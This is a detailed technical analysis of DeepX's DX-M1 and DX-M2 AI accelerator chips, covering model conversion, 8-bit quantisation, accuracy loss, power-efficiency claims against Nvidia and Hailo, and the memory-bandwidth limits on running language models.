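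In an older brochure, DeepX claims that its NPU uses almost 98 per cent of available resources. If "resources" means MACs, the company's own speeds don't support this. The large detector YOLOv8l reaches about 71 per cent of the peak rate, and SSD-VGG16, an older detector with mostly big, regular convolutions, reaches about 78 per cent. (Both percentages are based on doubling the catalogue's operation counts, because it apparently counts a multiply-add as one operation.) These are good results for an accelerator. DeepX may have meant something else by the 98 per cent, such as the best single layer, but the brochure doesn't define the figure.

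### Converting a model trained on a GPU

Developers normally train their models on Nvidia GPUs, using a programming framework such as PyTorch. The DX-M1 can't run these models directly, so DeepX's software package, DXNN, converts them with a compiler called DX-COM and then runs them on the device with a program called DX-RT.

After training a detector on photographs of pavements, the delivery robot's developer would first export it to ONNX, a neural network file format that most frameworks can write. The file contains the weights and an ordered list of operations, but not the training code.

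DX-COM then converts the model's numbers from 32-bit or 16-bit fractions to 8-bit whole numbers, because the NPU works only with those. It can read the range of the weights from the file, but the range of the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, depends on the pictures. DX-COM therefore calibrates the model by running it on sample pictures, 100 by default, and recording how large the activations get. According to DEEPX's *Execution of DX-COM*, the developer can base the range on the extreme values or on the default, a moving average, which gives less weight to one odd picture.

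The calibration images should look like what the camera will see. If the robot works at night but the developer calibrates with images of sunny streets, the ranges will usually be wrong. Ultralytics' *DEEPX Export* warns that its four default images are only good enough for a trial.

Finally, DX-COM turns the operations into commands for the NPU and writes everything into one file. The whole export of YOLO26n, Ultralytics' smallest current detector, takes under half a minute on a server, or about two minutes with full optimisation. The export doesn't need a GPU or a DeepX chip, but it must run on a Linux PC with an Intel-type processor, so a developer can't do it on the Raspberry Pi that will run the model.

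The NPU can't run some operations, and DEEPX's *Supported ONNX Operators* lists the limits. For example, the standard convolution filter must be smaller than 16 by 16, and the NPU can enlarge a grid by copying pixels only if the scaling factor is a power of two. The input size must also stay fixed, so a model converted for 640-pixel pictures must be converted again for larger ones.

If a model includes an operation that the NPU can't do, DX-COM either stops with an error or leaves that part of the model to the host's processor. Even common models can need the host. When Ultralytics converted YOLO26n, DX-COM put the main part of the detection version on the NPU and the rest on the host, but it could put the whole classification version on the NPU. Sixfab's *Supported Models Catalog* warns that the switch to the host can happen without notice, so the developer may notice only that the robot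 is slow.

DX-COM has an experimental option that moves as much work as possible onto the NPU. DeepX recommends it for devices with weak processors but cautions that some models may give unexpected results. The other remedy is to replace the problematic operation and retrain the model, which takes far more time than the conversion.

### How 8-bit conversion changes a number

Storing numbers in fewer bits is called quantisation. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so the compiler has to map a continuous range onto 256 steps. The standard formula is

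q = round(x/s) + z

where x is the original number, q is the whole number that replaces it, s is the size of one step (the scale), and z is the whole number that stands for zero (the zero point). The chip recovers an approximate value with x ≈ s × (q − z).

Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 0.8. The range is symmetrical, so z can be 0, and the whole numbers from −127 to 127 cover it. The scale is 0.8/127, or about 0.0063. Dividing a weight of 0.5 by the scale gives 79.375, which rounds to 79. Converting back gives 79 × 0.8/127, or about 0.4976, so the weight has changed by 0.0024, or about half a per cent. Rounding can't change any weight in this layer by more than half a step, about 0.0031.

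The zero point is useful when the range is lopsided. Many layers output no negative numbers, only a range such as 0 to 6. With z = 0, the negative 8-bit integers would be unused. Setting z = −128 instead lets a step of 6/255 spread all 256 values over the range, so 0 becomes −128 and 6 becomes 127. The input to MediaTek's 8-bit version of YOLOv8s, by contrast, has a symmetrical range of almost exactly −1 to 1, with a scale of 0.0078.

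One extreme value can make the other weights in a layer less precise. If a single weight of 8 stretches the range from ±0.8 to ±8, each step becomes ten times as large, and a weight of 0.02 that would have been stored as 0.019 rounds to zero. The compiler can keep the range at ±0.8 instead, but then the weight of 8 is stored as 0.8. A good quantisation method chooses a range for each layer that balances these errors, though sometimes no range keeps both small.

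Quantisation saves power in two ways. A number takes one byte instead of four, so the same memory traffic brings in four times as many, and a circuit for multiplying 8-bit whole numbers is much smaller than one for 32-bit fractions. The scale hardly adds any work. When both zero points are 0, the sum of many weights times inputs is

Σ wx ≈ s_w × s_x × Σ q_w q_x

so the MACs can add up the products of whole numbers, and the chip multiplies by the two scales once at the end.

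### Accuracy after conversion

Small rounding errors can add up over dozens of layers or largely cancel out, so the only way to know their effect is to test the converted model. DeepX's catalogue gives accuracy before and after a standard conversion called Q-Lite and, for some models, a slower one called Q-Pro. The score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well their boxes and labels match those made by people. The score for classifiers is the percentage of pictures for which their first answer is correct.

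| Model | Task | Original | Q-Lite | Q-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Classification | 80.9 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| YOLOv8s | Detection | 44.8 | 44.0 | 44.1 |
| YOLO26n | Detection | 39.9 | 39.3 | – |
| DeiT-Base | Classification | 83.1 | 78.5 | – |
| OSNet 0.5 | Classification | 69.4 | 58.5 | 63.9 |
| YOLOv9-C | Detection | 52.2 | 41.0 | 45.5 |

Most of the detectors in the catalogue lose less than one point in conversion, which few customers would notice. But YOLOv9-C loses 11, and the slower conversion recovers less than half of that. Size doesn't explain the loss, because GELAN-C, a close relative with the same number of weights and operations, loses only 0.4. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a model will convert well because a similar one did.

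Some results in the catalogue look too good. The score of YOLO26-seg-l, which traces the outlines of objects, rises from 39.7 to 44.6 after conversion. Rounding can improve a score slightly by chance, but a gain of nearly five points is unlikely. DeepX may well have measured the two versions differently. This casts little doubt on the results for the detectors, whose original scores look normal.

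DeepX has made stronger claims elsewhere. On its technology page, it says that 8-bit conversion usually reduces accuracy by 5 to 10 per cent on other companies' chips, and it promises accuracy on a par with GPU. DEEPX's *Smarter than GPU* claims that its method can beat the 32-bit original, and reports that the accuracy of one version of ResNet-50 rose from 75.9 to 76.7. But that result seems to belong to a variant called IQ8-Master, which requires the full set of labelled training data, and more training can improve a model whatever chip it runs on. The ordinary variant scored 75.7, slightly below the original.

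Companies that work with DeepX give less flattering figures. Sixfab's *Deployment Workflow* tells customers to expect a loss of about 2 per cent. Ultralytics, a DeepX partner, tested a DX-M1 in a Raspberry Pi 5 and found that the YOLO26n detector's score fell from 47.6 to 46.6, while the classification version's fell from 43.1 to 33.3 per cent. Ultralytics used small test sets (128 pictures for the detector), so its exact numbers are not very reliable, but DeepX also reports a larger than usual fall for the classifier, from 71.4 to 67.9 on a different set of pictures.

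A one-point drop in the average could be spread evenly over all 80 kinds of object, or it could fall mostly on small, distant pedestrians, where errors matter most for the delivery robot. The developer therefore needs to test the converted model on the robot's own pictures, as Ultralytics also advises.

### Leaving Nvidia's software

A trained network is fairly easy to move to the DX-M1 because ONNX describes it without reference to any particular chip, but the rest of a robot's software is harder to move. Developers have written a great deal of code in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, and that code doesn't run on a DX-M1. It may, for example, correct a lens's distortion, combine images from several cameras or work out where the robot is. A developer who drops the GPU has to find or write a replacement for each of these functions and then retest the whole robot.

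Nvidia also supplies tools for every stage of the work. It says its robotics platform, Isaac, combines simulators, training software, ready-made models and libraries that use CUDA. In one of Nvidia's example workflows, developers generate artificial training data in the simulator, train a navigation model and install it on a Jetson. Doosan Robotics, a Korean maker of robot arms, is building its new software on Nvidia's simulator, training tools and models together with the Jetson Thor, according to Nvidia. A company like Doosan would save some electricity by switching chips but lose tools that work well together.

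DXNN reduces the work of moving the network itself. The catalogue has 271 models that DeepX has already converted, and developers who use Ultralytics' software can convert a YOLO model with a single command. That is probably enough for a security camera maker, whose product may consist of little more than a detector and some ordinary code, but a robot maker needs much more.

DeepX's answer for robots is DX-Newton, a link to Nvidia's Isaac ROS. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is free software that divides a robot's program into parts which exchange messages, for example one that reads the camera and one that steers. Vadrevu, in *NVIDIA Contributes to Open Frameworks for Next-Generation Robotics Development*, describes it as the most widely used open framework for robots. Isaac ROS is Nvidia's collection of GPU-accelerated parts for it. With DX-Newton, a developer is supposed to keep the Isaac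 ROS program and replace only the part that runs the neural network. (DX-Newton has nothing to do with Newton, the physics simulator that Nvidia developed with Google DeepMind and Disney Research.)

Kim expects robot makers to develop on Nvidia's hardware and switch to DeepX's for mass production, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Become an Exporter of Physical AI*. This makes sense because power and unit cost matter little for a prototype but a lot for 10,000 robots. In April 2026, DeepX planned to finish DX-Newton by the end of the year. By late November, the company said it had passed a compatibility test with Nvidia's robot software, according to the headline of 권's report.

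ROS makes such a replacement possible in principle, because the steering part works the same whichever chip detects the pedestrian, as long as the message has the same form. But the rest of Isaac ROS still requires an Nvidia GPU. If the robot keeps its Jetson to run those parts, adding a DX-M1 saves less power and no money on the computer. A developer who removes the Jetson has to replace every part that relied on it. DX-Newton is therefore most useful for robots in which only the neural network uses the GPU heavily.

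Moving to DeepX also creates a new dependence. The compiler is proprietary, and DEEPX's *dx_com* restricts it to authorised customers. Its compiled files run only on DeepX's chips, and files from the latest version also need recent versions of DX-RT, the driver and the module's built-in software. A robot maker with thousands of machines in use would have to update all three together on each machine before installing a newly compiled model. But the developer still owns the original ONNX file, so leaving DeepX for another NPU should be easier than leaving CUDA.

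## What tests show about speed, power and heat

DeepX made its best-known performance claim at a press briefing on 14 April 2026. It said the DX-M1 uses 2 to 3 watts on average, is about 20 times as power-efficient as Nvidia's Jetson Orin on comparable workloads, and costs roughly a tenth as much. The Korea Herald reported this without specifying the AI model, numerical precision, frame rate or Orin version. Kim repeated the 20-fold figure to Reuters, and Jin's report of that interview also omits these details.

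The version matters because Orin is a family of small computers for robots and other machines, and a chip can't be 20 times as efficient as all of them on every task. NVIDIA rates the AGX Orin 32GB at 200 TOPS and lets customers set its power limit between 15 and 40 watts. It rates the smaller Orin NX 16GB at 100 TOPS and 10 to 25 watts.

### Where the factor of 20 may come from

According to Dong-A Ilbo's report on the same briefing, the DX-M1 ran YOLOv5s, a small object detector, at 590 frames a second in one demonstration, while a 200-TOPS AGX Orin reached 551. The newspaper doesn't report how much power either chip drew, but if the DX-M1 used 2 watts and the Orin 40, the DX-M1 was 21 times as efficient. At 3 watts, the factor drops to 14. So DeepX may well have compared its own chip's typical power with the Orin's highest power setting.

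A second comparison from the briefing gives DeepX a much smaller advantage. On the image classifier ResNet-50, DeepX claimed 498 frames a second per watt for the DX-M1 and 161 for an Nvidia chip using 40 watts. Dong-A Ilbo garbles the unit of the Nvidia figure, but it is almost certainly also per watt, because an AGX Orin can process far more than 161 frames a second in total. It needs only 0.64 milliseconds per frame at full power, according to Mobileye's *Benchmark Comparison*. If so, DeepX's advantage on ResNet-50 is about 3 times.

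The newspaper calls this an MLPerf test. MLPerf is an industry benchmark with common rules and public results, but a test can use the same model as MLPerf without following those rules. NVIDIA's *Jetson Benchmarks* lists the company's MLPerf results for Orin, some with the power of the whole system. DeepX's 498 is close to the 515 in its own catalogue, for which it measured the power of the "DX-M1 NPU chip only".

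The factor of 20 also predates the comparison with Orin. DEEPX's *DX-M1 AI Accelerator Brief* (2025) claimed it in September 2025 against unnamed "GPGPUs" (GPUs used for general computing). The performance chart in the *DX-M1 AI Accelerator Brief* (2026) uses the Jetson AGX Xavier, the generation before Orin, for comparison. Nvidia says the AGX Orin is up to eight times as fast as the Xavier.

### What counts as the chip's power

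A fair comparison uses the same model, input size and frame rate. Input size matters because a picture of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels has four times as many pixels as one of 640 by 640. The answers should be about equally accurate, since a chip can gain speed by rounding numbers more coarsely. The power setting should also be the same, because the AGX Orin takes 1.64 milliseconds to process a picture in its low-power mode and 0.64 milliseconds to process the same picture at full power.

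The last condition is whether the power figure covers the NPU alone, the module with its memory, or the whole computer. *Measuring the Power Efficiency of DeepX M1*, an article on the hobbyist site Hackster, shows how much this matters. It reports a test of a purchased DX-M1 module in a desktop PC, running DeepX's own ResNet-50 benchmark with a power sensor on the module's supply. The module processed 1,009 frames a second, about 5 per cent below DeepX's published 1,067, but used 4.7 watts. That is 214 frames a second per watt, less than half of the 515 that DeepX publishes.

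DeepX read a draft and confirmed the reason, which is that its figure leaves out the memory and the PCIe link to the host. Dividing 1,067 by 515 gives about 2.1 watts for the NPU, so the rest of the module used roughly 2.6 watts. The table compares each way of counting power with the 161 that DeepX gave for Nvidia. The last row adds an assumed 5 watts for a host computer.

| What the DX-M1 figure includes | Frames a second | Watts | Frames a second per watt | Advantage over 161 |
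|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPU only | 1,067 | 2.1 | 515 | 3.2 times |
| Whole module | 1,009 | 4.7 | 214 | 1.3 times |
| Module and a 5-watt host | 1,009 | 9.7 | 104 | 0.65 times |

The Orin's 40-watt figure is for a complete computer module, so the last row is the closest to an equal comparison. The Orin does better in that row.

But few small robots need an Orin at full speed. It reaches 161 frames a second per watt when processing about 6,400 frames a second, and a delivery robot with one camera needs 30. At that rate the DX-M1 would be busy about 3 per cent of the time. The Hackster author measured an idle power of 1.04 watts, or 0.74 with the PC's power-saving mode for the link, so the module would probably average about 1.2 watts. If the AGX Orin drew 15 watts for the same job, which is its lowest power limit, the module alone would be 13 times as efficient, or about 2.4 times with its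 5-watt host included. The Orin could draw less than 15 watts, however. DeepX's chip therefore has an advantage for light, steady work, but a factor of 20 requires generous assumptions.

The Hackster article concludes that customers could double the efficiency by soldering the chip onto their own circuit board instead of buying the module. That seems too optimistic, because the chip would still need external memory and a link to the host, which account for most of the extra power the module draws.

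### Butter on a chip

In autumn 2026 CNBC showed a demonstration in which DeepX put butter on its DX-M1 chip and on several unnamed rival chips. The butter sizzled within seconds on the rivals but stayed solid on the DX-M1. Kim said that all the chips were processing the same AI workload and that the DX-M1 was 25 to more than 40 degrees Celsius cooler. Tom's Hardware objected in *Bizarre AI chip demo uses butter* that nobody had said how fast each chip was working. Lowering a processor's clock speed keeps it cooler, so a chip may stay cool only because it takes longer to process each picture.

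DeepX had already shown a "butter benchmark" at the CES trade fair in January 2026, using butter that melts at 30 to 36 degrees, according to Dong-Ilbo's *딥엑스, AI칩 양산 7개월만에 8개국서 주문 27건* (2026). An earlier video, presented in DigiKey's *What happens when you put butter on an AI chip?*, compared the DX-M1 with only one competitor's chip.

DeepX has published one heat test that includes frame rates. In DIGITIMES's *Cutting power and costs*, an article with material from DeepX, the DX-M1 and a competing chip both ran the detector YOLOv7 at 33 frames a second. The DX-M1 settled at 61.9 degrees and the competing chip at 113.5. At full load, the DX-M1 reached 75.4 degrees and 59 frames a second, while the competing chip reached 114.3 degrees and 32 frames a second. This partly answers Tom's Hardware's objection, but the article doesn't name the competing chip or describe the cooling. Chips slow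 down when they overheat, so the competing chip might do much better with a heatsink.

A surface at 61.9 degrees melts butter, so the butter in the demonstration stayed solid only because the conditions were easier. The outside of a chip is cooler than its core, and the demonstration may have used a light workload or ended early. Melting a 10-gram knob of butter straight from the fridge takes very roughly 1,000 joules, so a 3-watt chip would need more than five minutes even if all its heat went into the butter.

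Outside DeepX's own tests, its chips and the Hailo-8, a rival accelerator from the Israeli company Hailo, differ much less in temperature. Sixfab's *Raspberry Pi 5 AI HAT Benchmark* (2026) compared three Hailo chips with the DX-M1M, DeepX's smaller module, on the same Raspberry Pi 5. Processing one frame at a time, the DX-M1M ran at 42 to 57 degrees and the Hailo-8 at 39 to 51, both with the same type of heatsink. The newer Hailo-10H reached 68 degrees with a different heatsink. Sixfab sells the DeepX board, so it had no incentive to overstate the DX-M1M's temperature.

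The DX-M1M also ran hotter under heavier loads. It averaged 66 degrees with eight frames in progress on YOLOv8x, a large object detector, and Sixfab recommends a heatsink and some airflow for such continuous work. DeepX told Dong-A Ilbo that the DX-M1 needs no separate cooling device. That may hold for a light load on an open bench, but a robot maker should test the chip inside the robot's closed case.

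### Tests against Hailo's chips

There are few independent tests of the DX-M1. Besides the Hackster article, the most useful is *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from Chonnam National University and ETRI, a Korean government research institute. The researchers connected the DX-M1, the Hailo-8 and the Hailo-10H in turn to the same host, a Jetson Orin Nano with its processor fixed at 1.728 gigahertz. They ran the same 5,000 test pictures through each chip, one picture at a time.

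The table gives their results with each company's recommended software. Delay is the time from loading the picture to the final answer. Accuracy is on a scale of 0 to 100, with the original model's score in brackets.

| Test | DX-M1 | Hailo-8 | Hailo-10H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, delay | 7.2 ms | 8.8 ms | 9.7 ms |
| YOLOv5m (detection), delay | 53.8 ms | 28.1 ms | 33.7 ms |
| YOLOv8s-pose (body positions), delay | 55.1 ms | 22.2 ms | 32.7 ms |
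| YOLOv5m, accuracy (45.2) | 43.7 | 39.2 | 42.8 |
| YOLOv8s-pose, accuracy (59.4) | 58.5 | 48.3 | 47.8 |

The DX-M1 was the slowest but most accurate of the three chips on both YOLO models. Its lead in accuracy was large for body positions, where it lost less than one point and the Hailo chips lost about 11. With the DX-M1 running YOLOv5m, the delivery robot rolls 8 centimetres before it has a result, compared with 4 with the Hailo-8. Most robots at walking pace could tolerate the extra delay to miss fewer pedestrians, but a fast drone might not be able to.

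Much of the DX-M1's delay probably comes from the host and the software. When Jo and colleagues used the same surrounding software for all three chips, the call to the DX-M1 alone took 97 milliseconds for YOLOv5m. With DeepX's own software, the entire job took 54 milliseconds. The NPU can't have taken longer than that, so a good part of the 97 milliseconds must have gone into handling data. The DX-M1 has three cores, so processing one image at a time also leaves most of it idle.

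The study also casts doubt on the chart in DeepX's 2026 brochure. DeepX used default settings and random calibration data to compile the models for the chip from an unnamed rival, "Company A". Jo and colleagues found that the recommended settings cut the Hailo-8's time for YOLOv5m from 40 to 23 milliseconds but hardly changed the DX-M1's. If Company A's tools behave like Hailo's, the default settings put its chip at a disadvantage. The researchers did not compare power use or efficiency, because the chips' power sensors covered different parts of the hardware.

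Sixfab's results differ from the Korean study's, probably mostly because of model size and workload. With eight frames in progress at once, the DX-M1M's NPU ran the large detector YOLOv8l at 50 frames a second, compared with 40 for the Hailo-10H and 20 for the Hailo-8. The Hailo-8 has no external memory of its own, so when a model doesn't fit on the chip, it has to load the model from the host in pieces. The DX-M1M keeps the whole model in its own memory, and processing several frames at once keeps its cores busy.

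DeepX's advantage doesn't extend to every kind of model. On DeepLabV3, which labels every pixel in a picture, the Hailo-8 reached 122 frames a second, while DeepX's DX-M1M reached 35.

Even the lead on large detectors mostly disappeared in a complete video pipeline, because the Raspberry Pi couldn't prepare images fast enough. All three chips ran YOLOv8l at 10 to 12 frames a second when processing one frame at a time. With eight frames in progress, the DX-M1M reached 23.7 frames a second, the Hailo-8 19.5 and the Hailo-10H 25.2.

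Sixfab measured the whole computer's power draw at the plug. Averaged over the detectors, the DX-M1M processed 1.69 frames a second per watt when handling one frame at a time, slightly less than the Hailo-8's 1.74. With eight frames in progress, the DX-M1M was more efficient, at 2.95 compared with 2.74. Both gaps are small enough that a buyer with one camera could choose on price or software instead.

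### How the DX-M1 compares on paper

The ratings and prices in the table come from the makers. The prices are for single boards, except those for Nvidia's NX and AGX modules, which apply to orders of at least 1,000. The Jetson prices are from launch and may have changed.

| Product | Type | Rated speed | Rated power | Memory | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepX DX-M1 module | Add-on | 25 TOPS, 8-bit | 5 W at most | 4 GB | $117–140 |
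| Hailo-8 board for Raspberry Pi | Add-on | 26 TOPS, 8-bit | About 2.5 W | Uses the host's | $110 |
| Hailo-10H board for Raspberry Pi | Add-on | 40 TOPS, 4-bit | About 2.5 W | 8 GB | $200 |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Super kit | Computer | 67 TOPS, sparse | 7–25 W | 8 GB | $249 |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin NX 16GB | Computer | 100 TOPS, sparse | 10–25 W | 16 GB | $599 |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin 32GB | Computer | 200 TOPS, sparse | 15–40 W | 32 GB | $899 |
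| SiMa.ai MLSoC | Computer on a chip | 50 TOPS, 8-bit | Depends on the board | Depends on the board | Depends on the board |

The speeds are hard to compare. Nvidia's "sparse" ratings assume that half of a model's weights are zero and the chip skips them, which roughly doubles the figure. The Hailo-10H's 40 TOPS is for 4-bit numbers, which are easier to multiply than 8-bit ones. Nvidia's newer Jetson Thor is much larger, uses much more power and costs much more than the others.

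SiMa.ai, an American company, is the hardest to compare with DeepX. *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (Baltieri and Peruzzi, 2026) covers its MLSoC, both Hailo chips and seven other accelerators, but not DeepX's DX-M1. A buyer choosing between DeepX and SiMa.ai would have to run their own test.

### A tenth of the cost

DigiKey lists the DX-M1 module at $117.30, and *Самый экономичный ускоритель ИИ?* (2026) gives $140 for electronics maker DFRobot's version. The AGX Orin 32GB cost almost eight times as much as the $117.30 module at launch, close to DeepX's claim, while the Orin Nano kit cost about twice as much. If the customer also has to buy a host computer for, say, $100, the DX-M1 set-up costs about a quarter as much as the AGX Orin and nearly as much as the Orin Nano.

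DeepX has reasons to expect low manufacturing costs. 아시아경제's *한국을 피지컬 AI 수출국으로"…딥엑스, 삼성 2나노 적용 'DX-M2' 로드맵 공개* reports that the chip has less than a quarter of the area of a competitor's, so one silicon wafer yields more than four times as many, and that 91 per cent of the chips work. According to DEEPX's *AI Accelerator Products Brief* (2025), using less on-chip memory, which is expensive, also cuts the cost of parts. Customers save less because they have to buy separate memory chips, whose price can rise.

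DeepX also argues that its chip would be cheaper to own even if competitors gave theirs away. This can be true against a GPU that draws 40 watts around the clock. Over five years, such a GPU uses about 1,750 kilowatt-hours, which costs $210 at 12 cents each, more than the price of a DX-M1 module. If the GPU were switched on for only eight hours a day, its electricity would cost $70.

The 2026 brochure makes the same claim about "competitors" in general, but the broader claim is wrong. If another NPU continuously drew 3 watts more than the DX-M1 for five years, the extra electricity would cost about $16. Cooling might add to that, but it would hardly add $100.

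### What a Jetson includes

A Jetson is a complete computer with a general processor, a GPU, memory, circuits for decompressing video, and connections for cameras and other sensors. Nvidia supplies the operating system and software with it. The DX-M1 has none of this except its own memory, so it depends on its host computer for the rest.

A weak host can therefore slow the whole system, and the Raspberry Pi limited an accelerator capable of 50 frames a second to 11. A Jetson can decompress video without burdening its main processor, and its GPU can also do jobs such as building a map. A DX-M1 customer has to choose a host that can do these things or manage without them.

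An add-on is the better buy when the machine needs a capable host anyway. A factory PC that already controls a conveyor belt has a processor, memory and an operating system, so adding a detector may take only a free slot and a $117 module. Hyundai and Kia's robotics laboratory replaced a design based on a Texas Instruments chip with a DeepX chip and a host processor from the Chinese company Rockchip, and cut its costs considerably, according to Dong-A Ilbo. The newspaper doesn't give the amount, but the comparison covers complete designs, which are what a robot maker has to pay for.

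## The DX-M2 and language models on five watts

Unlike the DX-M1, the DX-M2 is for models that write: language models, and vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. With one of these on board, the delivery robot could follow an instruction like "leave it with the guard if nobody answers" without contacting a server. In DEEPX's *CES 2026 Media Briefing* (2026), the company said that the chip would run language models of up to 100 billion parameters on less than 5 watts. (Nearly all of a model's parameters are its weights.)

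Samsung has not yet made a DX-M2, so nobody can test one. But memory bandwidth largely determines how fast a chip can generate text, and DeepX has given a bandwidth figure, which is enough to check most of the claim by calculation.

### How memory limits text generation

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It first processes the whole prompt at once, in a stage called prefill. Then, in the decode stage, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

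In prefill, the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to every token in the prompt, much as the DX-M1 applies one filter at thousands of positions in a picture. In decode, the chip processes one token at a time, so it does only one multiply-add with each weight it fetches. It has to fetch the weights again for the next token because there are far too many to keep on the chip. *PIM-SHERPA* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Samsung researchers, therefore treats prefill as limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory bandwidth. Decode usually takes most of the response time, according to *CD-PIM* (2026), because the chip does prefill once per request and a decode step hundreds of times.

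This puts a ceiling on the speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

The active parameters are the ones the model uses for the current token. In an ordinary ("dense") model, that means all of them.

The DX-M2's memory bandwidth is 153.6 gigabytes a second, three times the DX-M1's, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-чипы DeepX DX-M2 обеспечат производительность до 80 TOPS при энергопотреблении 5 Вт* (2026), which relays a report in EE Times. That matches exactly the capacity of 128 data lines of LPDDR5X, a faster version of the DX-M1's memory, at 9.6 billion bits a second each. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters, takes up 4 gigabytes when quantised to 4 bits. The chip has to read the whole model for each token, which takes 26 milliseconds and limits it to 38 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token, about 16 billion operations,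 would take 0.2 milliseconds at the chip's rated 80 TOPS, so the NPU's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

The TOPS figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast the chip will generate text. Flaherty reported that the target in 2025 was 40 TOPS. Doubling it to 80 shortens the wait before the answer starts but makes almost no difference after that. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, perhaps a picture and an instruction, Llama 3.1 8B would need 0.2 seconds at peak speed instead of 0.4 before it starts answering.

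Data centres largely avoid the problem by answering many people at once, since one read of the weights can produce a token for each of them. A robot normally has one conversation at a time, so a model running on board can't share each read among many users.

### Ten to thirty tokens a second

To run a dense model with 100 billion parameters at 4 bits each, the DX-M2 would have to read 50 gigabytes of data per token, so it could generate at most three tokens a second. DeepX's larger figure applies only to mixture-of-experts models. These models divide many of their layers into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The memory has to hold every expert, but the chip reads only the ones the router picks.

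At its April 2026 briefing, DeepX said the chip could run ordinary models of up to 20 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models of up to 100 billion, at 10 to 30 tokens a second, Dong-A Ilbo reported. *ИИ-ускоритель от DeepX обещает запускать модели на 100 млрд параметров*, another account of the EE Times report, indicates that about 3 to 20 billion parameters would be active. The table shows the ceilings at 4 bits per parameter. DeepX plans one module with the full bandwidth and a smaller one with half. The last column assumes the chip reaches three-quarters of its theoretical bandwidth, roughly what the DX-M1 achieves with AlexNet and VGG11.

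| Active parameters | Data read per token | Ceiling at 76.8 GB/s | Ceiling at 153.6 GB/s | Three-quarters of 153.6 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 51 tokens/s | 102 tokens/s | 77 tokens/s |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 19 tokens/s | 38 tokens/s | 29 tokens/s |
| 20 billion | 10 GB | 7.7 tokens/s | 15 tokens/s | 11.5 tokens/s |

The claim fits within these limits. Running 20 billion active parameters at ten tokens a second leaves little room for inefficiency, and the smaller module couldn't reach that speed without some additional technique. Thirty tokens a second is possible with up to about 10 billion active parameters, or fewer than 8 billion at the more realistic bandwidth.

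A test on real hardware supports the same conclusion. Samsung ran Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights on its own AI chip with ordinary LPDDR5X memory and got 27 tokens a second, according to ServeTheHome's *Samsung LPDDR5X-PIM at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). At that speed, the chip reads about 108 gigabytes a second. One of Samsung's memory packages supplies only 76.8, so the chip probably had two, which would give it the same bandwidth as the DX-M2. At the same efficiency, a model with 20 billion active parameters would run at about 11 tokens a second.

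For a model with 3 billion active parameters, 30 tokens a second even looks modest. DeepX may be allowing for 8-bit weights, which halve the speed, for the smaller module, or for long conversations. A model stores data about every earlier token in a key-value cache, which it rereads for each new token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache holds 65,536 numbers per token. After 32,000 tokens, it takes up 2.1 gigabytes at 8 bits per number, which cuts the ceiling from 38 tokens a second to 25. The DX-M2 is supposed to support TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing this cache.

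The DX-M2 is also supposed to support speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens from one read of the weights. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt. If the small model guesses four tokens, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, each pass yields (1 − 0.7⁵)/(1 − 0.7), or about 2.8 tokens on average. The ceiling for 20 billion active parameters would rise from 15 tokens a second to about 43, before accounting for the time the small model takes. Mixture-of-experts models gain less, because the router may pick different experts for each guessed token, and the chip then has to read them all. It isn't clear whether DeepX's figure of 10 to 30 tokens a second already includes the gain from this technique.

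Even the slowest speed, ten tokens or about seven English words a second, is faster than people talk. That is fast enough for a robot to answer questions or plan a delivery, but not to steer. A 20-token decision takes 0.7 to 2 seconds, during which the delivery robot rolls 1 to 3 metres, so a small vision model would still have to avoid the pushchair. Models that reason in writing before they answer are a worse fit, because a thousand tokens of reasoning would take about 30 to 100 seconds.

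### What the five watts include

Like the DX-M1's, the DX-M2's power figure is easy to misread because it covers different parts in different versions of the product. The specifications below come from ServerNews. The last column gives the size of the model whose weights would fill the memory at 4 bits each.

| Version | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small M.2 module | 24 GB | 76.8 GB/s | 5 W (chip 3 W, memory 2 W) | 48 billion parameters |
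| Large M.2 module | 48 GB | 153.6 GB/s | 8.5 W (chip 4.5 W, memory 4 W) | 96 billion parameters |
| Module or card with external memory | Up to 96 GB | 153.6 GB/s | 5 W for the chip alone | 192 billion parameters |

A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 50 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it doesn't fit on the 48-gigabyte module. In practice it takes up more than 50, because 4-bit formats also store a scale for each small group of weights, and the key-value cache uses memory too. A developer could compress the weights to about 3.5 bits each, which would lose some accuracy, or choose a slightly smaller model.

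Otherwise the customer needs the version with external memory, whose 5-watt figure excludes the memory. Judging by the 48-gigabyte module, memory running at full bandwidth would add at least 4 watts. So the company's headline claim of 100 billion parameters on less than 5 watts is at best true of the chip alone. The chip and memory together would draw about 9 watts, not counting the host computer.

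Nine watts is still very little for a model of that size. Nvidia rates its Jetson Thor at 273 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 40 to 130 watts. The Thor does far more arithmetic and is a complete computer, but its maximum text-generation speed is only 1.8 times the DX-M2's. If actual chips match DeepX's figures, the company's power advantage could be larger for language models than in the DX-M1's market, where Hailo's chips are about as efficient.

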